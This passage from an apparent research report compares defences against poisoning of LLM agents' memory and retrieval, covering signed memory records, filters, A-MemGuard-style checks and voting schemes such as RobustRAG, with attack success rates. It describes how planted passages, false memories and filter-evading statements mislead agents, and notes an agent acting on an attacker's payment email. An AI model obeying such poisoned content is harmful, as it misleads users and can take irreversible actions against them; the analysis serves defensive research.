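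In SMSR's experiments, a filter that combined banned words, a measure of unusual text and a test for outliers did almost nothing against false policy statements in ordinary business language. Attack success was 100% when the researcher wrote the statements to evade the filter. The two papers' results are consistent with each other if filters detect the style of a particular attack rather than its falsehood.

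A defence with a certificate can still perform worse than one without. In the store of 20 honest entries, a defence modelled on A-MemGuard cut attack success to 3.8%, compared with 8.0% for SMSR. The A-MemGuard-style defence compares the agent's answer with one made without memory, and uses the memory-free answer if they differ. Because it works partly by ignoring memory, it might also lose private facts that the model couldn't have learned in training.

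### Signed records

Signing verifies the source of a record but not its content. In *SMSR*, a trusted server uses a secret key to compute a tag for each new memory from its text, session and time. At retrieval, the system discards any memory without a valid tag. Someone who breaks into the database can insert text but can't produce a valid tag without the key. In tests, signing reduced the success rate of such insertions from 93–100% to zero.

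A valid tag shows that a record came through the approved route and hasn't been changed since, but not that the record is true. When a legitimate user gave the agent false information, the server signed the record and the attack still succeeded 93–100% of the time. In another test, the attacker only talked to the agent, which wrote and signed the false memories itself. Those memories reached the candidate pool in every trial, so the only protection came from the random runs and voting, which cut attack success from 65.3% to 5.3%.

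An attacker who stole the key or gained access to the signing server would also defeat the method. Replacing the key regularly limits the damage but invalidates every memory signed with the old one. Signing does little for web pages and incoming emails, whose authors don't use the system's server. If the agent saves text from a page as a memory, the signature covers the agent's copy and doesn't show whether the original author was honest.

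Signatures can still help with voting. Each tag records a session, so an operator could give each session one vote, however many records it contains, or give each user one vote across all their sessions. That would bring the number of poisoned votes closer to the number of attackers, which may be easier to limit than the number of poisoned records.

### Tasks that don't divide into votes

A model that reads passages separately can't answer questions that need facts from several of them, such as the earlier question about the birthplace of a building's architect. RobustRAG can group neighbouring passages, but the two that a question needs may not be next to each other in the ranking. Grouping also reduces the number of votes. Ten passages in pairs give five votes, and two planted passages can corrupt two of them.

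Results on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on multiple articles, are mixed on how much this matters. In Quan and colleagues' tests without an attack, RobustRAG was 16 to 21 points less accurate than ordinary RAG on HotpotQA, compared with 6 to 11 points on NQ. In Tan and colleagues' tests, by contrast, RobustRAG gained two points on HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, and with Vicuna-7B it lost 11 points on HotpotQA and 19 on NQ. Models may be able to answer some HotpotQA questions from one passage or from what they already know.

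With random sampling, the model can combine passages only if a run draws all the ones it needs. When each run reads five of 20 passages, two particular passages appear together in about 5% of runs, so a correct answer that depends on both would almost never win a majority. ReliabilityRAG handles questions that need both passages better if both survive its filter, since the model then reads them together. But the filter may discard them, because it first has the model answer from each passage alone and drops any passage that doesn't yield an answer.

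Voting is also harder to apply to reasoning. A system can compare the final answers of several runs, but every run may repeat the same poisoned step in a long argument. Comparing the steps themselves is difficult because two sound arguments may share none. The votes are independent only if the runs rely on different sources.

Voting on actions is harder still. All these defences were tested on answering questions, not on carrying out tasks. An agent would have to propose each action several times and vote before doing anything, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone. Two commands can look different but have the same effect, which would split the vote unless a judge recognised them as equivalent. If the runs choose different first steps, they will also read different files afterwards, and their later proposals may no longer be answers to the same question.

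Even with a good way to compare actions, an agent often has just one source, such as an email that asks for an urgent payment. Running the agent five times on that email would give five votes, but an attacker who wrote the email would influence all five.
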